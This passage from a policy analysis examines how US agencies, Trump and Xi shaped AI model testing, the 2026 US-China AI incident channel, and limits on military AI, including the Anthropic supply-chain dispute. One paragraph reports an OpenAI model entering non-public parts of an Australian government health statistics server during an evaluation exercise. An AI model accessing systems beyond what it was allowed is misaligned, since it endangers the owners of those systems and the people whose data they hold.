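The halt wasn't complete. In July the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it judged was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anybody can download) at its release. It also published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with its British counterpart of another Chinese model. These exceptions complicate the story, because a unitary-actor analyst would expect a state in a technology race to publish the weaknesses of Chinese models while keeping quiet about American ones.

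Khanna pointed out that the latest reports on Chinese models had stopped covering propaganda and censorship. Trump's AI plan had directed the centre to study both and publish evaluations as appropriate. A government focused on beating China had good reason to advertise those findings, so competition explains only part of the pattern.

Fall resigned as the centre's director in July, and Commerce said it would name a replacement within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, filled in and was still doing both jobs in November.

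In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. It looks as if Commerce lost a turf war, but a senior Commerce official said Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, around April. The official may have wanted to make a defeat look voluntary. If the invitation was real, Lutnick was sharing control before the fight over the order had properly begun.

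By early November, the staff had begun reporting informally to the White House. ABC News reported that critics feared the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others hoped that being closer to Trump would bring the centre more prominence and money.

Drezner's trade-off between surviving and thriving applies well here. While the centre was part of NIST, it had expertise but little influence. At the White House, it may gain influence over release decisions, which would narrow the gap between its expertise and its authority, but it could lose the freedom to report unwelcome results.

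The move also supports Krasner's view that presidents can rearrange the players when they want to. Just Security, a national security law site, similarly argues that the June order is typical of Trump's preference for broad discretion and deals with private companies over ordinary rules. That account explains the informal reporting line, the pressure on OpenAI and the secrecy better than either of the other theories do, but it is less useful for explaining why the Treasury got the clearinghouse.

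### Is the government keeping its promise?

The order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

The order never required the framework to be public, so keeping it secret doesn't break the promise. But secrecy hides most of what outsiders would need to judge whether the government is testing the right models. They don't know how capable a model has to be to qualify, which companies have signed up, how many of the 30 days those companies allow, or what happens if a test goes badly. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the approval process in June "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS, and no information made public since then would let anyone check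 whether it has improved.

Fairly good evidence suggests that the government gets early access to some models. OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before its launch, and the NSA had a key role in a testing programme by late August. Companies also have a strong reason to cooperate after what happened to Anthropic. The government probably (perhaps 80 percent) saw most of the leading American models released that autumn before the public did. This wouldn't show that the voluntary design was working, because companies might have cooperated out of fear of an export-control letter.

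It is much less certain whether the tests find anything or whether anyone acts on the results. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and how it was tested. According to Transformer, the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute found and none that the Commerce centre found. Some American findings may be classified, but on the public record the British government has been more useful in testing American models than the American government has.

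Money and staff also appear limited. A loan from a government technology fund raises the centre's budget to about $15 million this year, still only about a sixth of what the British institute gets. CISA, one of the three agencies in charge of the framework, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and has had no Senate-confirmed head since Trump took office. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that the NSA escaped deep cuts but lost leaders in a political purge last year. These limits could therefore weaken the testing programme even if the agencies now agreed about everything.

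In September Trump asked the leading companies for another promise, this time of "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News found that his administration hadn't said how it would monitor them.

Congress could make the testing harder to neglect by passing the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee worked on in late June. The bill would write the centre's existing duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of whether it needs more authority. It wouldn't require a company or the NSA to act on a test result.

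## Did leaders or agencies decide what the United States and China agreed?

In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, while the Commerce Department and national security aides were fighting over who should test frontier models. The two leaders added a channel for AI incidents in September and a pledge about military AI in November. American agencies still hadn't settled who controlled testing, and China still had no body with clear authority over frontier risks. These agreements show that leaders can reach agreement before their agencies do.

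That counts against a strong version of bureaucratic politics, at least as an explanation of how states make commitments. But the agreements required so little that few agencies had a reason to resist them.

### Five meetings

At a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, according to Fudan University. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. China's foreign ministry had its department for North America and Oceania lead the Chinese team. The CAC, the NDRC and the science and industry ministries played a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American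 chip controls. The two sides issued no joint statement and agreed on no project.

| Meeting | Who led | AI terms | Who has confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Geneva**, May 2024 | White House and State Department; China's foreign ministry | None | Each side published its own summary |
| **Lima**, November 2024 | Biden; Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both |
| **Beijing**, May 2026 | Trump, with Bessent; Xi | A government dialogue on AI | China formally; Trump and Bessent only in interviews |
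| **Washington**, September 2026 | Trump, after talks led by Bessent; Xi, after talks led by Vice Premier He Lifeng | The dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | Both, but only the US says they agreed on the name "super intelligence" |
| **Shenzhen**, November 2026 | Trump, with Bessent; Xi | "Minimum guardrails"; humans involved in major military decisions | The military terms are in Bessent's words only |

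China's foreign ministry announced the Beijing agreement on May 19. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit listed 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the renewed listings of more than 400 beef plants, but left out AI. Asia Society treats the omission as an early sign that the two governments weren't equally ready for the talks. Trump's doubts could explain it just as well. He told Fox News it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing." Bessent was more enthusiastic, and told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

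By early September the Americans had a longer agenda. They wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that AI labs in both countries "police themselves", according to Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026). They also wanted to raise distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of another company's model, because they suspected Chinese firms of copying American models this way. Bessent and He discussed AI on September 20 during trade talks in New York, with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also present (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)).

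None of those items appeared in the terms that the two governments published after the leaders met that week. China's version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

The White House's wording, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, was nearly the same. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November and used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, which it said both leaders had adopted. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Neither version defines an incident. It was also unclear what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"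 dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The Shenzhen terms are even looser. The leaders met for an hour on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

The next day Bessent described the military pledge in two ways, both of which AsiaOne quotes. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." An attack by a single drone would fall under the first version but perhaps not the second. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons but was stronger, because it required human control rather than involvement.

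### Who decided?

Officials from at least half a dozen agencies met in Geneva without agreeing on anything, and six months later the two presidents produced the Lima statement. In 2026 the negotiators were mostly economic officials, and they reached an agreement within days. Krasner would have predicted roughly this. The president chose who negotiated, and Bessent has said that Trump directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

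Trump also seems to have decided how far the agreement would go. On the morning he met Xi in Washington, he posted that superintelligence would be a big topic "but I want to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026)). During the visit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The dialogue and warning channel are consistent with these statements, since neither restricts the technology.

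His administration also opposes global rules for AI. After the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Earlier that month, the United States had urged the G20, the group of large economies, not to write AI rules.

China accepted the American format but kept its own position. When a reporter suggested that the new channel looked more like the American approach than the Chinese one, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Yet China had signed the Carolina Principles, a document from the G20 innovation meeting that discourages AI-specific regulation. These positions could reflect ministries with different aims, or one government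 that wants influence at the UN and no foreign limits on its companies.

The agency account explains part of what was agreed. Bessent proposed the incident alerts at the New York talks, and five days later the leaders adopted a channel for them. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that his department had been working with the 11 largest American banks to fix software flaws that new models might exploit. A Treasury secretary dealing with those flaws would want early warning of AI-driven attacks. If the State Department's arms control bureau had led the talks, the agreement might have focused more on nuclear escalation and less on hacking.

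But that is the influence of one official whom the president trusted, and it didn't require a fight between agencies. There is no public sign that the Pentagon, the NSA or Commerce objected to the channel or to the dialogue. A hidden objection could have removed something firmer, such as the plan for labs to police themselves, but that would have mattered only if Trump and Xi had both been willing to accept it. There is perhaps a one in ten chance that an American agency blocked a stricter agreement that both leaders would have approved.

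### Testing the expertise-authority gap

Asia Society's June analysis argues that the problem comes after leaders agree, when the bodies that can test models have no power to act on the results and the bodies with that power lack the skill to test. It doesn't claim that agencies stop leaders from agreeing.

A working agreement on AI incidents needs somebody to evaluate models, set thresholds, reconcile economic and security interests, and approve a response. If nobody does one of these tasks, the leaders' endorsement will probably produce little more than a way of talking.

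The Geneva meeting fits this argument only loosely. Asia Society says the channel didn't survive the change of president mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, by contrast, describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. When specialists disagree about who had the expertise, it is too easy to fit the theory to the result.

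The timing is also a problem, because the channel was already idle when Trump took office. The two sides had held no second round in the eight months between Geneva and Biden's departure. However, the Commerce centre did have technical staff, and it survived the same change of president with its testing agreements largely intact.

The promise in Lima that humans will decide on nuclear strikes provides very little evidence for choosing between the theories. It doesn't require anyone to evaluate a frontier model, so the gap shouldn't have prevented it, and no other theory implies that it should have been difficult.

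The 2026 summits are a fairer test because Asia Society wrote before most of them. It said that each government's choice of agency to lead the dialogue would show how it saw the problem. Washington chose the Treasury. One of Chen's sources said Beijing might consider Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates technology policy, to lead its side, but He Lifeng, who runs the trade negotiations, sat across from Bessent in New York. Neither Bessent's own staff nor He Lifeng's can test a model, but both men have regular access to their president, which the Geneva delegations lacked. The new arrangement therefore has more authority than the old one and possibly less expertise.

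Chen reports that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, sounded out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals. Governments often use private go-betweens, but his role suggests that no office in Washington had established contacts with the right people in Beijing. Asia Society found that American officials, including those at the Commerce centre, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers.

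On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This will be a harder test, because finance officials can announce such an exchange but need others to carry it out. The natural American participant is the Commerce centre, which had no permanent director and was being drawn into the White House. The nearest Chinese equivalent is CnAISDA, a network that doesn't test models itself. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary didn't mention testing. If testers from both countries are meeting regularly by the end of 2027, Asia Society will have been too pessimistic, though it allowed one to two years for some kind of technical channel to emerge.

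### The quarrel over chips

The clearest difference between American agencies concerned a related subject, the sale of advanced AI chips to China. In May, CNBC asked Bessent about approvals for Chinese purchases of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. He said he knew nothing about them and that such decisions belonged to Commerce. That is better evidence of poor coordination than of rivalry, because Bessent didn't say he objected.

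By November, Bessent had said publicly that the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disagreed about chip restrictions. He spoke after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of spying for China. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Commerce tightened the restrictions again. The new rules also covered data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. After the summit, Bessent played down the disagreement and said that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions."

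Commerce's pressure on China did not stop the AI agreement that the Treasury was preparing in the same week, though a forecaster might have expected it to. Xi met Trump, and after the trip Bessent called the military pledge one of its main achievements.

The quarrel still matters. Chinese officials have complained about chip controls since Geneva, and Brookings lists how the controls relate to the dialogue among the questions the two sides need to settle. Lutnick's Commerce Department administers those controls, so Bessent can't offer China the concession it would probably value most unless Trump tells Commerce to go along. That limits what Bessent can ask for in return, such as access to test results.

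An analyst who treats the United States as a single actor would see no quarrel between departments to explain. On this view, the United States wants both to slow China's progress and to avoid an accident, so it restricts chips and opens a warning channel. Treasury Secretary Bessent described the policy in almost these terms, saying that the military pledge had nothing to do with competition and that American labs needed to keep their lead. This view explains the combination of policies well, but not why Bessent had told the public that the two departments disagreed.

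### A channel without a known desk

The incident channel shows the gap between making a commitment and keeping it. As of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes. Nor had they announced a separate date for the November exchange. If the leaders' hour-long meeting in Shenzhen counts as that exchange, the governments met their deadline, but the meeting was not really a working session on AI.

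A June 2026 incident shows why the details matter. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during what the company called an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the server had belonged to a Chinese ministry, OpenAI would probably have known first and would have had to tell someone in Washington. That person would have had to judge whether the event was serious, get permission to admit it to a rival, and find a Chinese official who could tell an accident from an attack.

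Christopher LaRoche makes a similar point in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article described by EconoTimes. The two countries have no shared criteria for when to send a warning and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Each missing piece fits a bureaucratic account to a different degree:

- **Staffing** fits it best. The Treasury, the NSA, CISA, the Commerce centre and the National Cyber Director all have some claim to run the American end, and choosing one could reopen the fight over the June order. But nobody has reported a fight over the channel itself.
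- **The threshold** fits less well. Even a united government would struggle to define a serious AI incident, and it might prefer to leave the definition open.
- **Follow-up** is ambiguous. Governments can't easily plan a response before they know what they would be responding to.

It is also too early to call the channel a failure. Trump and Xi created another body in May, the Board of Trade, to manage trade in non-sensitive goods. The White House said in September that the board had begun operating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry dated the board's first meeting, held by video link, to November 13. So even a body with experienced trade officials behind it took six months to meet. On the same schedule, the incident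 channel would hold its first meeting in late March 2027.

In the earlier illustrative forecast, the check on staffing came after three months, which for this channel is December 25. Missing that date would be a bad sign, but the Board of Trade would also have missed a three-month deadline.

### Is distrust enough?

The simplest rival explanation is that Washington and Beijing don't trust each other, and would have agreed on the same thin terms however well their agencies worked together. Both sides have shown plenty of distrust. Bessent said in May that he didn't think there would be any AI talks if China were ahead. In July, Asia Times found Chinese commentators arguing the reverse, that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing. They also predicted that American controls would tighten whatever happened.

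Distrust could keep governments from using even a well-staffed channel, as a rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose an American model accidentally breaks into a Chinese network, and admitting it does the United States 3 units of harm by exposing a weakness. Without a warning, there is a 20 percent chance that China will mistake the accident for an attack. A warning that China believes lowers this to 5 percent. Warning China is worthwhile if such a mistake would do the United States more than 20 units of harm, because 15 percent of 20 is 3. If China believes only half of such warnings, the risk falls by 7.5 percentage points instead of 15, and the mistake would have to do more than 40 units of harm. With less trust, the United States would report only the most dangerous accidents.

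The agencies' lack of skill would also leave the channel unused. A government with an expertise-authority gap may not find out about an incident in time, or may find out and have nobody with permission to call. Outside observers could not distinguish this from a distrustful government deciding not to report an incident it knows about.

They differ on the steps that don't require trust. Telling the other side whom to call reveals almost nothing and doesn't require believing anything it says. Washington and Moscow kept crisis contacts open through much of the Cold War, when they trusted each other less than Washington and Beijing do now. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, similarly argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Distrust is therefore a poor explanation for an unstaffed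 channel, though a good one for a vague threshold. The governments may, however, have exchanged names in private.

Testing is harder to attribute to either leaders or agencies. Chinese researchers argue that a proper safety assessment requires access to the model, and Asia Society notes that Americans can easily hear this as a request for their technology. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details, but warned that distrust could hinder even those. The two countries would face this problem even if both had excellent testing agencies.

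Distrust and Trump's own reluctance are enough to explain the terms of all three 2026 agreements, and agency division adds little. It may do more to explain what happens to the AI channel, but so far the only evidence is a few weeks of public silence, which also fits secrecy and ordinary slowness. If neither side has shown any sign of a responsible office by the end of March, the agency explanation will deserve more weight. In September, the Pentagon and China's military, which both have standing offices for crisis communication, agreed to conclude a memorandum on it "as soon as possible". If they finish it while the AI channel remains empty, distrust between the two states will not explain the difference well.

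### What to expect in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade agenda is already crowded, because they still have to finalise tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what to do about a truce that expires on January 10, 2027.

The other G20 members are unlikely to add much on AI safety, so anything new on AI will probably come from Trump and Xi. Washington had cut back the summit's agenda by July and saw it largely as a backdrop for the two leaders' meeting, according to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*.

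The two governments will most likely repeat the September and November terms. There is perhaps a one-in-four chance that either publicly names an office to run the channel by the end of the summit, and less than a one-in-ten chance that they publish a shared definition of an incident. The list of attendees may be more informative than the joint language. If Bessent and He bring somebody from the Commerce centre and somebody from the CAC or one of its technical bodies, specialists who understand the models will finally be able to talk to officials with direct access to the presidents.

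## Do militaries block the limits on military AI that diplomats negotiate?

On November 20, 2026, the day Bessent told CNBC about the Shenzhen pledge on military AI, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon gave up almost nothing under the pledge but could lose a good deal under a treaty, so the Geneva talks are a better place to look for a military veto.

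Officers and military lawyers sometimes want limits on military AI themselves, and a state may refuse any limit that its rivals refuse, whatever its ministries think. These are two reasons to doubt the simple prediction from bureaucratic politics that diplomats negotiate limits and the armed forces block them.

### Who signed what

Governments have held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) since 2023. The US State Department launched its own declaration at the first. The United Nations has also discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms such as incendiary weapons and booby traps.

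| Commitment | United States | China | EU governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Hague summit's "Call to Action"**, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Most endorsed |
| **US-led political declaration**, 2023 | Wrote it | Didn't endorse | Most endorsed |
| **Seoul summit's "Blueprint for Action"**, September 2024 | Endorsed | Didn't endorse | Most endorsed |
| **A Coruña summit's "Pathways to Action"**, February 2026 | Didn't endorse | Didn't endorse | 22 of 27 endorsed |
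| **Proposal to negotiate a binding CCW protocol**, November 2026 | Opposed | Reportedly willing | Mostly in favour; accounts of France and Germany conflict |

The first four are voluntary, yet support has fallen. More than 60 countries backed the Seoul document, but only 40 had backed the A Coruña one by late February, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. A later list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names.

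Five EU members are missing from that list: Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia. The first four border Russia, and in 2025 their defence ministers jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. Defence ministries may have prevailed there because those countries feel threatened, but Finland, which has a much longer border with Russia, endorsed the document, and so did Ukraine, which is fighting Russia with drones.

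The Dutch and South Korean defence ministries also co-hosted the first two of these summits with their foreign ministries. At the third, Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans described governments as facing a "prisoner's dilemma", since each wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Brekelmans thought the speed of Russian and Chinese development made it more urgent both to build military AI and to work on its responsible use. Forecasters therefore can't assume that a defence minister will argue only for building it.

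### The Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon adopted a policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, before the UN talks had begun. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces use them, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent.

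Commanders don't want weapons that pick the wrong target, so some favour limits on military AI. In 2017 General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking American officer, told senators that the military should keep its ethical rules so that it didn't release robots that nobody could control.

The Pentagon updated the directive on January 25, 2023. Three weeks later, at the summit in The Hague, the State Department's senior arms control official, Bonnie Jenkins, presented the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It asks governments to check that their weapons are lawful, train the people who use them, test systems throughout their working lives and be able to switch them off. Pentagon policy already required nearly all of this. Almost 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024.

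In this declaration, the State Department proposed that other countries adopt roughly the policy the Pentagon already followed, so the Pentagon had little to block.

The February text called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version that November left this out. The Pentagon is unlikely to have pushed for the removal, because it had promised in its own 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop". Another government may have objected to the clause, but there is no public record of who did.

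### What changed under Trump

The United States endorsed the Seoul document under Biden and declined the A Coruña one under Trump. It also voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and against a similar one in 2025. Directive 3000.09 stayed the same throughout. The armed forces' lasting interests do not easily explain why these positions changed with the president.

However, the Pentagon's leadership changed too. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he didn't want lawyers to be "roadblocks". Military lawyers are the people in the armed forces most likely to defend limits. The dismissals make it harder to treat the military as one player with one ideal point, since a defense secretary and the officers below can want quite different things.

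In June 2026 Trump issued a new policy, The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It gave the State Department only one task, to develop a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI. It also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and the accompanying guidance, which had prohibited several uses of AI, including taking people out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The rescission may not have changed American practice on nuclear launches, since Biden and Xi had also affirmed in Lima that humans should control those decisions.

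The memorandum is consistent with the Pentagon having prevailed over the diplomats, but also with Krasner's view, in which a president who wanted faster adoption of AI would have assigned the work this way. There is no account of the State Department asking for a bigger role and losing.

#### Deleting rules that Washington already had

In early September, a group of government experts met in Geneva to finish a draft text on autonomous weapons. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats pushed through large cuts behind closed doors on the last day. According to Xinhua's summary of the same investigation, each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the edits. The deleted passages would have required weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable",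 asked states to consider ethics, and had people review AI-selected targets before a strike.

Several of these passages resembled the Pentagon's directive. Trump's June memorandum also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." So three months after the president imposed this requirement on the Pentagon, American diplomats were removing it from an international text.

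This is evidence against the idea that militaries dislike limits as such. A better explanation is that Washington didn't want other governments to help define "reliable". Halperin's point that agencies value autonomy would predict this, but so would a unitary-actor model in which a powerful state protects its freedom of action. It would help to know whether the American lawyers came from the State Department or the Pentagon, but neither summary includes this.

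Another possible explanation is that the Pentagon was rewriting the directive that month, and diplomats wanted to avoid promises that the new version might break. By late September, after the 90 days had run out, the government still hadn't published it. Trump's memorandum leaves Hegseth a lot of room, so the new directive will help show what the Pentagon wants. If it keeps the two reviews and the wording on human judgment, parts of the Pentagon probably value those rules for their own sake. If it drops them, the deletions in Geneva will look more like a preview of Pentagon policy.

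#### Anthropic's two conditions

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved the same concern about outside control. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

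Courts have disagreed about whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's statements. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

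The June memorandum had already made the Pentagon's position general policy. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or significantly change an AI system the forces depend on without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the contract rule is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic case. Horowitz oversaw the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon.

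The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the department most resists limits that outsiders can enforce. No diplomat had negotiated Anthropic's conditions, so the case doesn't show the military defeating the State Department. During the dispute, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no wish to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, but it would not let a supplier hold it to that. It would object for the same reason, and more strongly, to a treaty that let other governments judge American weapons.

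### Five days in Geneva

The CCW's 128 member states met on November 16 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on AI weapons. Support was strong. In late October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject, and Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish a year sooner. Campaigners thought only about a dozen states opposed a binding agreement, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

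A dozen opponents were more than enough to block the proposal, because the CCW works by consensus and any one member can stop a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traced how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty and clearly assigns blame, but gives a specific account of how the text changed from one version to the next.

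| When | What the text would have had states do |
|---|---|
| **Before the conference** | Negotiate a binding protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| **Friday afternoon** | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| **Saturday, about 2 a.m.** | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
| **Saturday, by 3:30 a.m.** | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

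The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write the text and will then recommend whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). This barely counts as an AI safety commitment, since the states have promised to work on rules but not to adopt any.

The Pentagon had an interest in the collapse of the talks, but it may not have caused it. It had set up its own working group on autonomous weapons by early November, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), and it was also setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command. But the United States seems to have been the more flexible of the two main opponents. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately stalling while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous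 Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Even so, the Americans' own proposal would have taken five years.

Even if the State Department had wanted a binding treaty and had somehow persuaded the Pentagon, Russia would almost certainly have blocked it. A different American position alone would probably have had no better than a one in twenty chance of producing a binding mandate.

Russia's behaviour is a good example of Putnam's small win-set. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing agreement to "negotiations" of any kind, and Løvold heard delegates in the corridors talk about a two-level game. The Russian defence ministry may have refused to let the diplomats compromise, or everyone in Moscow may have agreed with each other and used the missing instructions as an excuse. Outsiders have no evidence about the Russian ministries' positions,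 and the majority made its concessions without finding out which explanation was true.

### China's narrow ban

In April 2018 China's diplomats told the same UN forum that they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they did not propose a ban on developing them. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, pointed out that on the same day the Chinese air force had released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms.

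The two are easier to reconcile than they look, because China defined the weapons very narrowly. Its 2018 position paper listed five characteristics:

1. The weapon is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and injures without distinguishing between targets.
5. It can learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

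A 2022 Chinese paper kept these five characteristics as its definition of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and proposed to ban weapons that have all five and regulate the rest. Few generals would order a weapon with all five. The ban would not cover a drone swarm that finds and attacks tanks without human approval if its commander can call it back, or if it can tell a tank from a bus.

The People's Liberation Army could therefore support this ban without losing anything. That fits the bureaucratic account, in which the foreign ministry gets a position that other countries like and the army gets a definition that doesn't restrict its programmes. It fits the unitary-actor model equally well, because a state that wanted credit for restraint without giving anything up would choose the same words. China may also expect others to block a treaty. In Geneva this November it was among the states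 that said they supported a new protocol or would accept one, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian, but because Russia and the United States resisted, China did not have to show whether it would follow through.

*Harnessed Lightning* (Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, 2021) examined 343 Chinese military contracts from 2020 for AI-related equipment. The purchases included autonomous vehicles and tools for intelligence analysis and target recognition. Procurement records like these show some of what the army is buying, but they can't show whether it lobbied over the 2018 definition or whether anyone consulted the army about it.

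Chinese military specialists also show signs of caution. Sam Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found many worries about poor data and untrustworthy systems. An army that emphasizes central political control has reason to distrust a weapon that acts without orders. But China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders can't tell whether those worries have become rules.

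The summits are just as hard to interpret. China endorsed the 2023 document and neither of the later ones. Its delegate declined to sign in A Coruña but called for openness, exchanges with all countries and transparent policies, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The army may have objected to the later, more detailed texts. But two months after China refused the Seoul document, Xi agreed in Lima to human control over nuclear decisions, so the army evidently can't stop every limit on military AI. China may just prefer making promises to Washington or at the UN over signing documents that American allies drafted.

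### Why European law leaves out defence

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. If a police force later uses the same system for ordinary policing, the Act applies.

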